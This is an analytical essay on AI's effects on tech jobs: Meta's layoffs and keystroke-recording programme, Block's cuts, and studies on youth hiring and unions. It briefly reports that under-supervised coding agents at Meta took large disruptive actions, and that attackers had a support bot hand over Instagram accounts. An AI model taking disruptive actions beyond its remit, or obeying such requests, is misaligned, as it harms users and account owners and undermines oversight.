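Zuckerberg had some evidence that smaller teams could manage the work. In January Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that output per engineer had risen by 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. It had risen by 80% in a year among the heaviest users of AI, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Small teams can also decide faster, because fewer people have to agree.

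Zuckerberg may also have feared waiting to reorganise. Orosz suggests in The Pragmatic Engineer that he worries about a start-up doing to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace. Facebook overtook Myspace in April 2008, and Myspace lost more than 40 million monthly visitors over the next three years, although it had employed twice as many people as Facebook. On this argument, it is too late to reorganise once users start leaving.

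The difficulty is the size of the cut. If each person's output grows by a factor of *g*, a team can do the same work with 1/*g* as many people, so it can shrink by a fraction 1 − 1/*g*.

| Basis | Output per person (before = 1) | Largest cut that keeps output the same |
|---|---|---|
| Li's figure for all engineers | 1.3 | 23% |
| Li's figure for the heaviest AI users | 1.8 | 44% |
| Needed for the deepest scenarios | 2.5 | 60% |

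Even if every engineer had matched the heaviest users, a team that lost 60% of its people would have produced less than before. If agents wrote code instantly, the hypothetical engineer who spends 40% of the week coding would still have the other 60% of the work to do, so a team of such engineers could shrink by at most 40% without producing less. Project OT therefore depended on agents also taking over much of the testing, reviewing and planning.

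Very small teams also have fewer people to share on-call duty and cover absences. Engineers take turns being on call, which means responding when a system fails at night or at the weekend. In a team of 12 that rotates weekly, each person is on call for about four weeks a year, but in a pod of four it is 13 weeks. Orosz thinks a healthy rotation needs at least six people. If one member of a small pod is ill and another is on holiday, the remaining two or three have to do all the work.

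Orosz agrees that engineering teams at start-ups are becoming much smaller. But those companies stayed small by hiring slowly, so they never had to remove most of a team and run its systems without the people who understood them.

### Recording keystrokes to train agents

Reuters reported in March that Meta was considering laying off 20% or more of its staff. Meta dismissed this as "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". According to TechSpot, leaders mostly avoided the subject with ordinary staff and told senior managers to say that jobs would "evolve" because of AI. Employees thus learned about the plan from journalists, while Meta was already making AI use part of their performance reviews.

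In April, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that recorded the keystrokes and mouse movements of its US employees to train AI agents to use computers as people do. Meta said AI models were good at research and coding but still struggled with ordinary actions such as choosing from a drop-down menu, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

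If an employee books a trip on a travel website, the recording captures each click and keystroke in order. A model trained on thousands of such sequences can learn which action usually comes next. Written instructions rarely contain this detail, so Meta needed the data. It told staff that its models "need real examples of how people actually use them" and that it used the recordings for nothing else, according to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*.

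Employees objected that the software could also capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and at first they could not opt out. Many also feared that they were training their replacements. Meta had changed the effort bargain without asking them. Engineers are normally paid to produce software, but Meta was now also getting a record of how they worked, which might help it manage without them.

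Staff filled the internal network with complaints, and some confronted Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, who led the AI overhaul. A staff petition to end the recording had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later more than 1,800. The signatories made up about 2% of Meta's workforce, but a larger share of the American staff whom the software recorded.

Meta first made a partial concession by letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. A pause protects a password only if the employee remembers to use it before typing. The organisers said they would keep demanding that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

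Later in June a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations. Meta then suspended the programme. The protest had already won an exemption for some staff, but the security failure was the immediate reason Meta stopped recording everyone else. Meta said that taking part would be optional if recording resumed, but it did not cancel the programme or say whether it had used the data to train any model.

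### Layoffs and transfers in May

On 20 May Meta began sending dismissal notices region by region, some as early as 4 a.m. local time, according to Hoodline (2026). It cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its staff, and moved about 7,000 other people into AI teams. It also withdrew thousands of job openings.

Together, the layoffs and transfers took about 15,000 people out of their teams, or 19% of the workforce at the end of 2025. Some engineering units had lost as much as 30% of their staff by the end of May, and Orosz, who spoke to engineers, found that some teams had lost 30% to 40%. When a team loses 30% of its members but none of its duties, the remaining members each have 43% more work on average. By Li's figures, AI had made the average engineer only 30% more productive, which would not be enough to cover the extra work.

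Many of the transferred engineers went to Applied AI Engineering, a unit that writes software problems for training AI models. A problem might consist of a broken program and a set of tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. A model can attempt it many times and learn from the attempts that pass. Writing the tests takes engineering knowledge, because a bad test can reward a wrong solution. Meta said the unit's data helped to train a model it released in July, and people who moved there kept their jobs.

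Many of the engineers called the work rote, and others described it as menial data labelling. They had previously built products and had little choice about moving. Orosz (2026) spoke to teams that had lost key engineers to the unit, along with knowledge of their systems that nobody else had. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, he argues that for two decades Meta had given engineers the freedom to do good work, and that its leaders were now demolishing that culture.

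The pods created uncertainty about who was in charge. Under what Meta called the "village approach", a unit head oversees 30 to 50 people while pod leads run the daily work without formal authority. One pod lead complained of having no manager training and no access to the tools for rating staff. Meeting 40 people for half an hour each takes a unit head 20 hours a week. Unit heads who spend less time with staff may be rating people whose work they hardly know. Segal and Rachitsky found that the quality of a person's manager was the best predictor of burnout, so the change could harm staff even if it saves money.

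Employees replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, presumably a reference to "the elephant in the room". The share of favourable answers in Meta's half-yearly Pulse survey fell from 74% to 55%. Bosworth admitted that morale was near its worst in 20 years, according to The Dallas Express. International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg Orders Surviving Meta Staff to Have Fun* reports that, a few weeks after the layoffs, Zuckerberg invited staff to a company-wide AI hackathon in July, and employees openly rejected it in internal messages.

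The Pulse survey polls Meta's own employees over time, so it avoids some of the problems of surveys that anyone can answer. But the recording, the layoffs, the transfers and the pressure to use AI all happened within a few months, and a single score can't show how much each contributed.

### What the agents produced

In June Bosworth posted figures comparing Meta's output with a year earlier. Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220%, while changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen by 36%. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap between commits and releases on GitHub.

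Meta's two figures measure different kinds of work. An engineer who makes data storage cheaper helps the company without giving users a new feature, so some of the additional code may have been worthwhile. A 36% rise in features is also a large gain. If all of it came from AI and headcount had stayed the same, Meta could have kept its previous output with about 26% fewer people. That is close to the company-wide cut the human-resources executive had projected, but far below the 60% in the deepest scenarios.

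The calculation also leaves out the time lost to technical and security failures. Internal posts showed that major incidents had risen by 40% from the previous year and that the time employees spent responding to them had risen by 70%, so each incident took about 21% more time on average. Engineers cannot build new features while they are repairing a service, however much code the agents write.

Infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems as early as March. In April, an internal post reported that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". In June, hackers used Meta's AI customer support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. Orosz writes that they only had to ask the bot to replace an account's email address with their own.

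AI agents may not be responsible for every additional incident. Teams had also lost people who knew how the systems worked, which makes faults harder to prevent and slower to repair. Code changes grew much faster than incidents, so the average change may even have become safer, but the total number of incidents matters more to users and on-call engineers than the rate per change. Meta declined to comment on the internal data.

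### Why Zuckerberg dropped the November cuts

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind on 19 May. *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* (Shanklin, 2026) blames AI that "wasn't good enough", and the dates mostly support this.

Bosworth's figures and the attack on Instagram accounts came in June, too late to have influenced the decision, though executives may have seen similar data earlier. But the warnings about reliability came in March and April, and by 19 May internal data suggested that agents were not delivering the expected gains. At a staff meeting in July, Zuckerberg conceded that agents had not accelerated as he expected over "at least the last four months", meaning since at least March.

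Weak results also explain why he kept one round of cuts and dropped the other. By Li's figures, Meta's existing gains could make up for a 10% cut, but a deeper one depended on agents continuing to improve.

Staff resistance probably also mattered. Reuters reported that employees were in open revolt by 19 May, and after the layoffs Zuckerberg wrote that Meta needed to give people more stability. But he still dismissed 8,000 people the next morning and continued the keystroke recording into June. If he did take the resistance into account, he may have been more concerned about engineers leaving than about the petition. Orosz describes a wave of resignations after the May cuts and argues that large layoffs prompt the best employees to leave because rivals want them most.

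Investors' doubts are the least convincing explanation. Some were asking what Meta had gained from its AI spending, but investors worried about costs would normally welcome layoffs. The analyst Mark Shmulik estimated in March that cutting 20% of staff would save $5 billion to $8 billion in 2027 and raise earnings per share by 4% to 7%, according to Fortune (2026). Meta has also not cut its AI spending. It plans to invest at least $130 billion in chips and other infrastructure in 2026, which analysts expect to use up its operating cash for the year.

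Shmulik's figures also weaken the argument that Meta needed the layoffs to pay for AI. A 20% cut would save the equivalent of only 4% to 6% of this year's planned investment, and a 10% cut about half that. That is still several billion dollars a year, which Shmulik expected Meta to spend on AI infrastructure rather than return to shareholders.

A November round may also have had less left to achieve, because 19% of employees were already out of their old teams. Meta said that the planning exercise had "ultimately resulted in moving thousands of employees to do priority work". This explanation is consistent with the agents' poor results, since Meta moved many engineers to produce data that might improve the agents.

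### Bosworth on extra days off

In early July an employee asked Bosworth whether AI productivity gains meant Meta could bring back "Meta Days", a cancelled scheme that gave staff a few extra days off. He replied, "Stop asking about Meta Days. It's very dumb," according to *Meta's CTO told employees to stop asking for more time off* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Business Insider report.

Bosworth's reason was that Meta's staff could do more for the people who use its products. According to TechRadar, he said that billions of people use them every day and that he spends any hour he gains on improving the products. He suggested that the employee's parents would think little of someone who asked for more holiday at every chance to speak to the boss. He later apologised for coming down "too hard" and accepted that the question may have been a joke.

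The answer has a serious argument behind it. Improving a product that billions of people use can do a great deal of good for each hour of work. Meta also competes with companies whose engineers may work longer, and its staff already have generous leave by American standards. *AI会让假期增多？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that they get four weeks a year plus public holidays, and that Meta replaced the cancelled scheme with two days off that staff can take when they like.

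But with that leave and about 11 public holidays, a Meta employee works roughly 227 days a year, so granting the request for five more days off would have reduced working time by only about 2%. If an engineer's output had risen by 30%, they would still produce 27% more than before, even with the extra week off.

Bosworth's own figures also cast doubt on what the extra hour produces, because Meta's code had grown much faster than its features. Salaried employees usually earn nothing extra for working it. Of the ways to divide AI's gains set out earlier, Bosworth chose more output in the same week, and the layoffs had already given Meta smaller teams. He refused to use any of the gain to shorten working time. Engineers whose teams had just lost a third of their members may have had no spare hour.

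### The lawsuit over who lost their jobs

Twenty-six employees whom Meta had selected for dismissal sued the company anonymously on 14 July in the federal court for Northern California. *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* reports their claim that the layoffs targeted people with disabilities and people who had taken protected medical or family leave.

They argue that Meta relied on several internal AI systems to produce the list of dismissals, rather than on the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work". They say these systems included an assistant called Metamate, "second-brain" agents that employees had trained, and tools that monitored keystrokes and activity. If those tools include the Model Capability Initiative, the claim contradicts Meta's assurance that it used the recordings only to train models.

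A system could disadvantage people on leave without anyone intending it. Suppose two engineers each use 10 million tokens in every month they work. One works all year and uses 120 million, while the other takes five months of parental leave and uses 70 million. Ranking them by yearly total puts the parent far below the colleague, but ranking them by tokens per month worked puts them level. The plaintiffs would have to prove that Meta used such data and did not adjust for absence.

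Meta denies the allegations. It told Reuters that "performance rating and promotion decisions were and are made by people, not AI". The statement does not address how Meta chose whom to dismiss. Even if managers approved every name, they may have worked from rankings that a system produced and had little time to question them. To show that people made the decisions in more than a formal sense, Meta would need evidence of what those managers saw and how often they disagreed with the rankings.

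### What staff won without a union

Labour organising at Meta grew during the dispute, but staff had no recognised union that could negotiate for them. They relied on petitions, internal posts, leaks to journalists and the possibility of resigning.

They won some changes. Besides the exemption from recording and the later promise to make it optional, executives let some transferred engineers return to their old teams and said the others could apply for other jobs at the company after their first assignment. Meta also improved office perks, and in September it dropped AI use from its review criteria. The cancellation of the November round may have been the largest gain, if the resistance contributed to it.

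Employees with rare skills had the most power. Meta built a human-resources tool to identify "Irreplaceable Talent", including possible "10X" performers, and planned to spend some of the savings from job cuts on large pay packages for top AI engineers. Meta has less reason to respond to a resignation threat from an employee it considers replaceable, and the people it dismissed in May could no longer make one.

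Staff did not win back the 8,000 jobs or get any say over the size of teams, and Meta kept the pods. The concessions are not in a contract, so Meta can restart the recording or transfer more engineers simply by announcing it, and an employee who objects has to organise another petition.

Zuckerberg's assurance about jobs is also narrow. He wrote that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", which leaves Meta free to cut individual teams now and make company-wide layoffs in 2027. In a recent essay he predicted plenty of jobs overall but acknowledged that "company sizes may shrink". In July he still expected agents to deliver benefits within three to six months. That period ends in January, a few weeks after his assurance expires.

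## Block's layoffs and the evidence on programmers' jobs

Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of Block, announced his company's layoffs on X and credited AI, whereas Meta's executives planned their cuts in private and dismissed early reports as speculation. Block owns Cash App, a payment and lending app, and Square, which supplies payment systems to shops and restaurants. On 26 February 2026 Dorsey told staff that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000.

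### Dorsey's reasons and the investors' response

In a letter to shareholders, Dorsey wrote that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". He argued that a much smaller team using Block's own tools could do more, and do it better, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). In a note to staff quoted by NewsX, he said the business was strong and that he preferred one deep cut because repeated rounds were "destructive to morale".

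Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, said AI advances over 18 months, including Block's own tool Goose, had convinced executives that small teams could now handle "really meaningful bodies of work" (Estrada, 2026, *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months*). Dorsey expected most companies to make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

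Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day. Investors could have welcomed the news without believing in AI, because the cuts would save $1 billion a year if each of the 4,000 people had cost Block $250,000 annually. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) puts the cost of the restructuring at about $495 million, which the savings would cover in about six months if the remaining staff could keep the business running.

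Block also had reasons to cut jobs that had little to do with AI. It had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, according to Mason's *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet*. On 7 February, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported a much smaller round of layoffs. AI did not improve enough in 19 days to explain the jump from 10% to 40%. Executives may already have been planning the larger cut, or they may have changed their minds about how many people they needed.

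Block may also have hired too many people in earlier years, as many technology companies did during the pandemic. A company that has overhired can dismiss some of its staff without a new tool to do their work.

Working on AI did not protect everyone at Block from losing their job. Fortune (2026) reports that one employee lost hers weeks after joining the company to build AI.

### How Block has done since

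In August, Dorsey said Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could copy its approach (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). Block's third-quarter gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) was $3.24 billion, up 22% from a year earlier, and its adjusted operating profit rose 92% to $923 million (品傳媒, *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調*, 2026). Block raised its forecast for the year, and its shares gained 15.3% the next day (SmartArena, *Block*, 2026).

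Block's gross profit per employee has roughly doubled, from about $266,000 a quarter to $540,000, if the company still has about 6,000 staff. But dismissing 40% of the staff raises that figure by two-thirds immediately, without any change in how the remaining employees work.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in operating profit almost entirely to Cash App's lending, which grew 40% to $19 billion. Lending more to customers takes money and a willingness to bear risk, and Block probably had most of the necessary software before the layoffs. Losses on transactions and loans grew 65.6% to $602 million, faster than lending. Block does not subtract these losses from gross profit. Subtracting them reduces gross profit growth from 22% to about 15%.

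Block's product development spending fell less than the layoffs might suggest. It was $636 million in the quarter, about $79 million (11%) less than a year earlier. That reduction equals less than a fifth of the $442 million increase in adjusted operating profit, although the layoffs probably also cut costs in other departments. Most of the dismissals may have been outside product development, or Block may have spent part of the savings on AI tools and higher pay.

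These results show that Block could lose 40% of its staff without obvious harm to its sales in the first seven months. That could be because AI had taken over the work or because the company had employed more people than it needed. Losing people who understand a system can take longer than seven months to cause trouble, so the results don't settle whether Block cut too many jobs.

Block now also has a commercial reason to attribute its layoffs to AI. It has launched Builderlab, which sells its internal AI tools to other companies, and expects its first direct revenue from such tools in the fourth quarter. Customers are more likely to buy them if they believe the tools let Block halve its staff.

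### When AI is a convenient explanation

Critics use the term "AI washing" for attributing layoffs to AI when a company made them for other reasons. Saying that AI can do the work makes layoffs sound like progress, whereas citing overhiring admits a mistake and citing weak sales alarms investors.

Companies can also have reasons to understate AI's role, as Meta did when it told managers to say that jobs would "evolve". Company announcements are therefore weak evidence for or against AI's role.

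AI can also cause layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. A company may dismiss engineers to pay for chips, and one analyst expected Meta to spend its savings this way. The engineers who remain then get no help from AI with their former colleagues' tasks.

More than 200,000 technology workers lost their jobs in 2026, by a count that KQED cites, and Block and Meta together account for at most 6% of them. The count doesn't show how many of those jobs AI replaced, and it probably misses many people who leave voluntarily under pressure. Microsoft, for example, was offering buyouts to 60,000 employees in the autumn, according to an Associated Press report cited in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

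A company's records would be better evidence than its announcement. If AI caused the layoffs, records from before the decision should show agents already doing some of the work, and the deepest cuts should be in the jobs where agents do the most work. The company also shouldn't need to hire contractors or engineers in another country for the same tasks a year later. If every department lost the same share of its staff, cost-cutting is a more likely explanation.

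Researchers could also compare companies. The figures below are invented, and each shows the average share of staff that a group of companies dismissed in a year.

| | Little use of AI | Heavy use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Steady share price | 3% | 5% |
| Falling share price | 12% | 14% |

In this example, heavy use of AI adds two percentage points to the share of staff laid off, and a falling share price adds nine. A company with both that dismissed 14% of its staff might credit AI, but it would have dismissed 12% without it. Real companies are harder to compare, because those in trouble may adopt AI faster than others to save money.

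Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) came close to making this comparison. They used the résumés of 62 million workers at 285,000 American companies, and counted a company as an AI adopter if it advertised for staff to build generative AI into the business. After adoption, junior employment at these companies fell sharply compared with other companies, while senior employment hardly changed. Junior employment fell because of slower hiring, not more departures.

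Up to 2025, therefore, adopting AI did not usually lead to large layoffs like Block's, though such layoffs may have become more common since. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) paper *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, and Block belongs to both industries.

### Three effects of automation

Economists have long argued about whether machines reduce the need for workers. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat each job as a collection of tasks and identify three effects of automation on the demand for labour.

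The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks people used to do. In software, an AI agent may now write the tests and fix the small bugs that a company once gave to its newest engineers.

The productivity effect occurs when automation makes a product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and companies need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. For example, a hospital that could never afford its own booking system might now commission one, and the developer would have to employ someone to find out what the nurses need.

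New technology also creates tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. Engineers now check the code that AI agents write, decide what an agent may change without approval, and write problems for training AI models. These tasks count as new work even when engineers dislike them, as many did at Meta. The tasks may not last, because companies already use AI to review code.

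The three effects don't automatically balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks roughly made up for displacement in the United States in the four decades after the Second World War, but not in the three decades after 1987. They were most worried about "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without saving much money. Suppose a bug fix costs $100 when an engineer does it and $95 when an agent does it and an engineer checks it. The engineer loses most of the work, but the price falls by only 5%, which will not attract many new customers.

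### Whether cheaper software means more engineers

Optimists argue that people want far more software than they can afford. Most companies have a list of projects that nobody has time to build. Programming has also become cheaper many times before, for example through easier languages and reusable code, and the number of programmers kept growing.

How far this argument holds depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which economists call the elasticity of demand. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about 2%. If each engineer's output grows by a factor of *g*, the price falls in proportion, and the elasticity is *e*, the number of engineers needed is multiplied by *g*^(*e* − 1).

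| Output per engineer (before = 1) | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 89 engineers | 100 engineers | 125 engineers |
| 2 | 71 engineers | 100 engineers | 200 engineers |

The table starts from 100 engineers. Better tools create engineering jobs if the elasticity is above 1 and destroy them if it is below 1, and both effects grow as the tools improve. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) makes the same point about AI and employment in general.

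The formula is too optimistic about engineers' jobs when companies sell the software, because the price also covers servers, marketing and customer support. If engineers account for a third of the price, a 25% gain in their output lowers the price by less than 7%. Sales would still have to rise by 25% to keep all the engineers employed, which requires a price elasticity of demand above 3. The optimistic argument is stronger for software that companies build for their own use, where engineers are most of the cost.

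Evidence on demand for software is mixed. App stores have many more new apps, but downloads have not kept pace. In Canada, employment in coding jobs grew between November 2022 and December 2025, according to a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), cited by Redim. The growth was mainly among people aged 30 to 49, while employment stagnated for coders under 30. Demand for software may be strong enough to keep experienced engineers in work without opening many jobs for beginners.

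### What payroll and hiring records show

Three studies from 2026 use large datasets to compare young people in the jobs that AI could most easily take over ("exposed" jobs in the table) with young people in other jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records from ADP. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, used official records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs. Statistics Canada used its regular labour force survey.

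| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29 |
| What the study counts | People in work | Permanent hires | Hires as a share of employees |
| Start | November 2022 | November 2022 | Six months before November 2022 |
| End | June 2026 | March 2026 | Six months before August 2026 |
| Exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

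The American figures imply that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not lose more of those they already had, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

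The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology companies and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't explain all of it. It also remained when they accounted for rising interest rates and remote work. It was largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, and did not appear consistently where people mostly use Claude for help with their own work.

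Accounting for education weakens the evidence that AI reduced young workers' employment. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main comparison, employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Graduates might be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, but language models are also good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, and some differences between the two groups of occupations began before ChatGPT. The researchers therefore describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI caused the decline.

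Departures fell along with hiring in France, which limited the effect on the number of jobs. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that young people's departures from exposed jobs fell by 23%. Suppose an employer has 100 young staff, and each year ten leave and it hires ten. If departures fall by 23% and hires by 28%, about 7.7 people leave and 7.2 join each year. The employer hires almost three fewer people a year, but the number of jobs shrinks by only about half a job a year, because most of the missing hires would have replaced people who decided to stay.

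This is still bad for graduates looking for a first job. The study estimates that French employers make about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29 in exposed jobs. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* found no significant difference in total employment between companies that reported intensive AI use and other companies.

The Canadian study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring fell faster in jobs less exposed to AI than in more exposed ones, the opposite of what would be expected if AI were displacing workers. Tahsin Mehdi, an economist who co-wrote the study, told CityNews that trade disputes, American tariffs and changes in immigration made AI's effect hard to isolate.

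The hiring rate in coding jobs fell by about a quarter, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But it had already halved before ChatGPT appeared, from above 5% in 2020 and 2021. Mehdi said companies may have overhired during the pandemic and were now adjusting, which observers sometimes mistake for an effect of AI. Overhiring is also one possible explanation for Block's layoffs.

Age differences may explain part of the disagreement. The Canadian group includes teenagers with part-time jobs in shops, who greatly outnumber young programmers, so a fall in hiring of 23-year-old coders would barely change the average. Other Canadian evidence is less reassuring. Bank of Canada research reported by The Logic found that people in highly exposed occupations had become much less likely to find work than people in the least exposed. The gap was 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 and 13.9 in 2025. The two groups lost or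 left jobs at about the same rate.

Results from the Nordic countries also conflict. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes a Swedish study which found that younger people were struggling more to get jobs in AI-related fields while employment among older workers was rising. The study attributed the general fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports that Norwegian researchers found no evidence that AI made young workers especially vulnerable, although 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. If use of AI alone reduced youth employment, Norway should have been among the first countries affected.

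Together, the studies are good evidence that young people in several countries are finding it harder to get hired into exposed jobs, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. They offer little evidence that AI has already caused mass dismissals. However, a recent wave of layoffs at a few companies like Block would not show up in them, because 4,000 people barely change an average over millions of workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study that found signs of more layoffs among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

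### Why slow hiring makes it harder to refuse work

Slow hiring affects people who have jobs, because it makes losing one more expensive. For example, a manager might ask an engineer who earns $15,000 a month to take over a departed colleague's project as well as her own. She thinks refusing would raise her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. If finding a similar job takes three months, dismissal would cost her $45,000 in lost pay, so the expected cost of refusing is $2,250. If it takes nine months, the expected cost is $6,750.

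Refusing now costs the engineer three times as much, even though her manager is no harsher and she is no more likely to lose her job. Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz made a general version of this argument in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), in which the prospect of unemployment makes workers work harder than they otherwise would. In terms of the effort bargain, the same salary buys more work because the employee's alternatives are worse.

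The French fall in departures is consistent with this, since people who expect a long job search tend to stay in their jobs. Fewer departures can then make searches even longer, because each person who stays leaves one fewer vacancy for somebody else.

Layoffs add to the remaining employees' work as well as their fear. After a 40% cut, each has 67% more work on average, unless the company drops some of it or AI does it. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, AI tools took ten months to raise output by about 46%, by the researchers' main estimate. If a company made the same cut as Block and got the same gain, its engineers would have to work harder or longer to make up the difference.

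Dorsey's single deep cut might reduce fear, because employees who expect new layoffs every few months can't settle down to work. But it also showed employees that a strong business doesn't protect their jobs, and his prediction that most companies would soon do the same gave them reason to doubt they could find a job elsewhere.

Fear can hurt employers too, because frightened engineers may agree to deadlines they know are unrealistic or keep quiet about faults, and those with the best offers elsewhere can still leave. Experienced engineers are in a better position than beginners to refuse extra work, since the studies found little or no decline in employment among older workers.

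### Junior engineers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach, but complements knowledge gained through practice. A new graduate knows a programming language and the standard ways to solve common problems, but a language model can write code in that language and apply the same solutions. An engineer with 15 years' experience may remember that the payment system fails when two refunds arrive at once, although nobody wrote that down.

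A company that stops hiring beginners saves money now but will need experienced engineers later. Suppose a junior engineer costs a company $60,000 more than their work is worth in the first two years. If the engineer then leaves for a rival, the rival gets a trained employee without paying for the training. Each company therefore has an incentive to let others train beginners. If they all do this, the industry will run short of experienced engineers in ten years unless AI can do their work by then.

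There is also a good case for hiring juniors. Their salaries are lower, and in the autocomplete trials and at the company with the doubling target, they gained about as much from AI as seniors did, or more. But experienced engineers have to check what beginners and their agents produce, and they are already reviewing far more code than before.

### Engineers in lower-wage countries

Many American technology companies also employ engineers in countries where salaries are lower, either directly or through contractors. AI could reduce this work, because companies have often sent abroad tasks that they could describe precisely in writing, and coding agents need the same kind of description.

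Lower salaries abroad remain a large advantage, however. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month in California and $4,000 abroad, and each uses $856 worth of Claude Code, the average at the company with the doubling target in April 2026, the tool adds 6% to the cost of the engineer in California and 21% to the cost of the one abroad. The engineer in California then costs about 3.3 times as much, down from 3.75 times without the tool. If the tool helps both equally, AI narrows the gap only slightly, and a company that can do the work with fewer engineers may still prefer to employ them abroad.

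Moving work abroad can also look like automation in national statistics. If a company closes 50 jobs in Seattle and opens 40 in Bangalore, American payroll records show only the 50 lost jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment gap between young workers in AI-exposed jobs and those in other jobs broadly remained when they took outsourcing into account, so outsourcing probably doesn't explain the whole American pattern. None of the three national studies tracks engineers employed abroad. Data on their employment would help show whether layoffs that companies attribute to AI eliminate work or move it to other countries.

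## Bargaining over AI: the ZeniMax contract and European works councils

Engineers who expect a long job search have little power to refuse extra work on their own, and few can bargain as a group. Unions represented 11.2% of American workers in 2025 but only 4.4% of those in computer occupations, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). In France, Germany and many other European countries, staff can also elect a works council, which the employer must inform or consult before certain decisions. Unions and works councils have begun to use their powers on AI, but they have gained more say over notice, monitoring and dismissal than over workload.

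### What American law gives engineers without a union

High pay and perks gave technology workers an "illusion of protection" that kept them out of unions, Tim Newman of TechEquity told Axios. The protection was partly real, because while companies competed for engineers, someone with a rival offer could often get a bigger raise than a union was likely to negotiate. Layoffs and slow hiring have weakened this reason to stay out of unions. Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member, described a "large groundswell" of organising among technology workers who had realised that good performers can lose their jobs overnight.

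The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. An employer may not punish staff for a petition like the one against Meta's keystroke recording. But the Act doesn't protect an engineer who complains only about their own workload, or a supervisor with real authority to discipline or direct staff. A fired employee who wins a case usually gets the job back and lost pay, sometimes years later.

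The employer can also ignore the petition, since it has to negotiate only when a majority of a group of employees has chosen a union. It must then bargain in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions and give the union the information it needs, but it doesn't have to agree to anything.

The Act also complicates the demand for AI working groups in the Amazon employees' open letter. The law bars employers from dominating or funding staff bodies that deal with them over working conditions, because companies once set up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. A working group that Amazon created and paid for could break this rule unless it had the power to make decisions. This rule is one reason American companies rarely have anything like a works council.

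### The contract at Microsoft's ZeniMax

ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, makes video games such as *Doom* and *Fallout*. In January 2023 it recognised a union of about 300 quality-assurance testers, who look for faults in the games. Microsoft had agreed to stay neutral while they decided whether to join, according to CODE-CWA, a campaign to organise workers in technology and games. The testers' union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), settled the AI clause with ZeniMax in December 2023, but the full contract took until June 2025.

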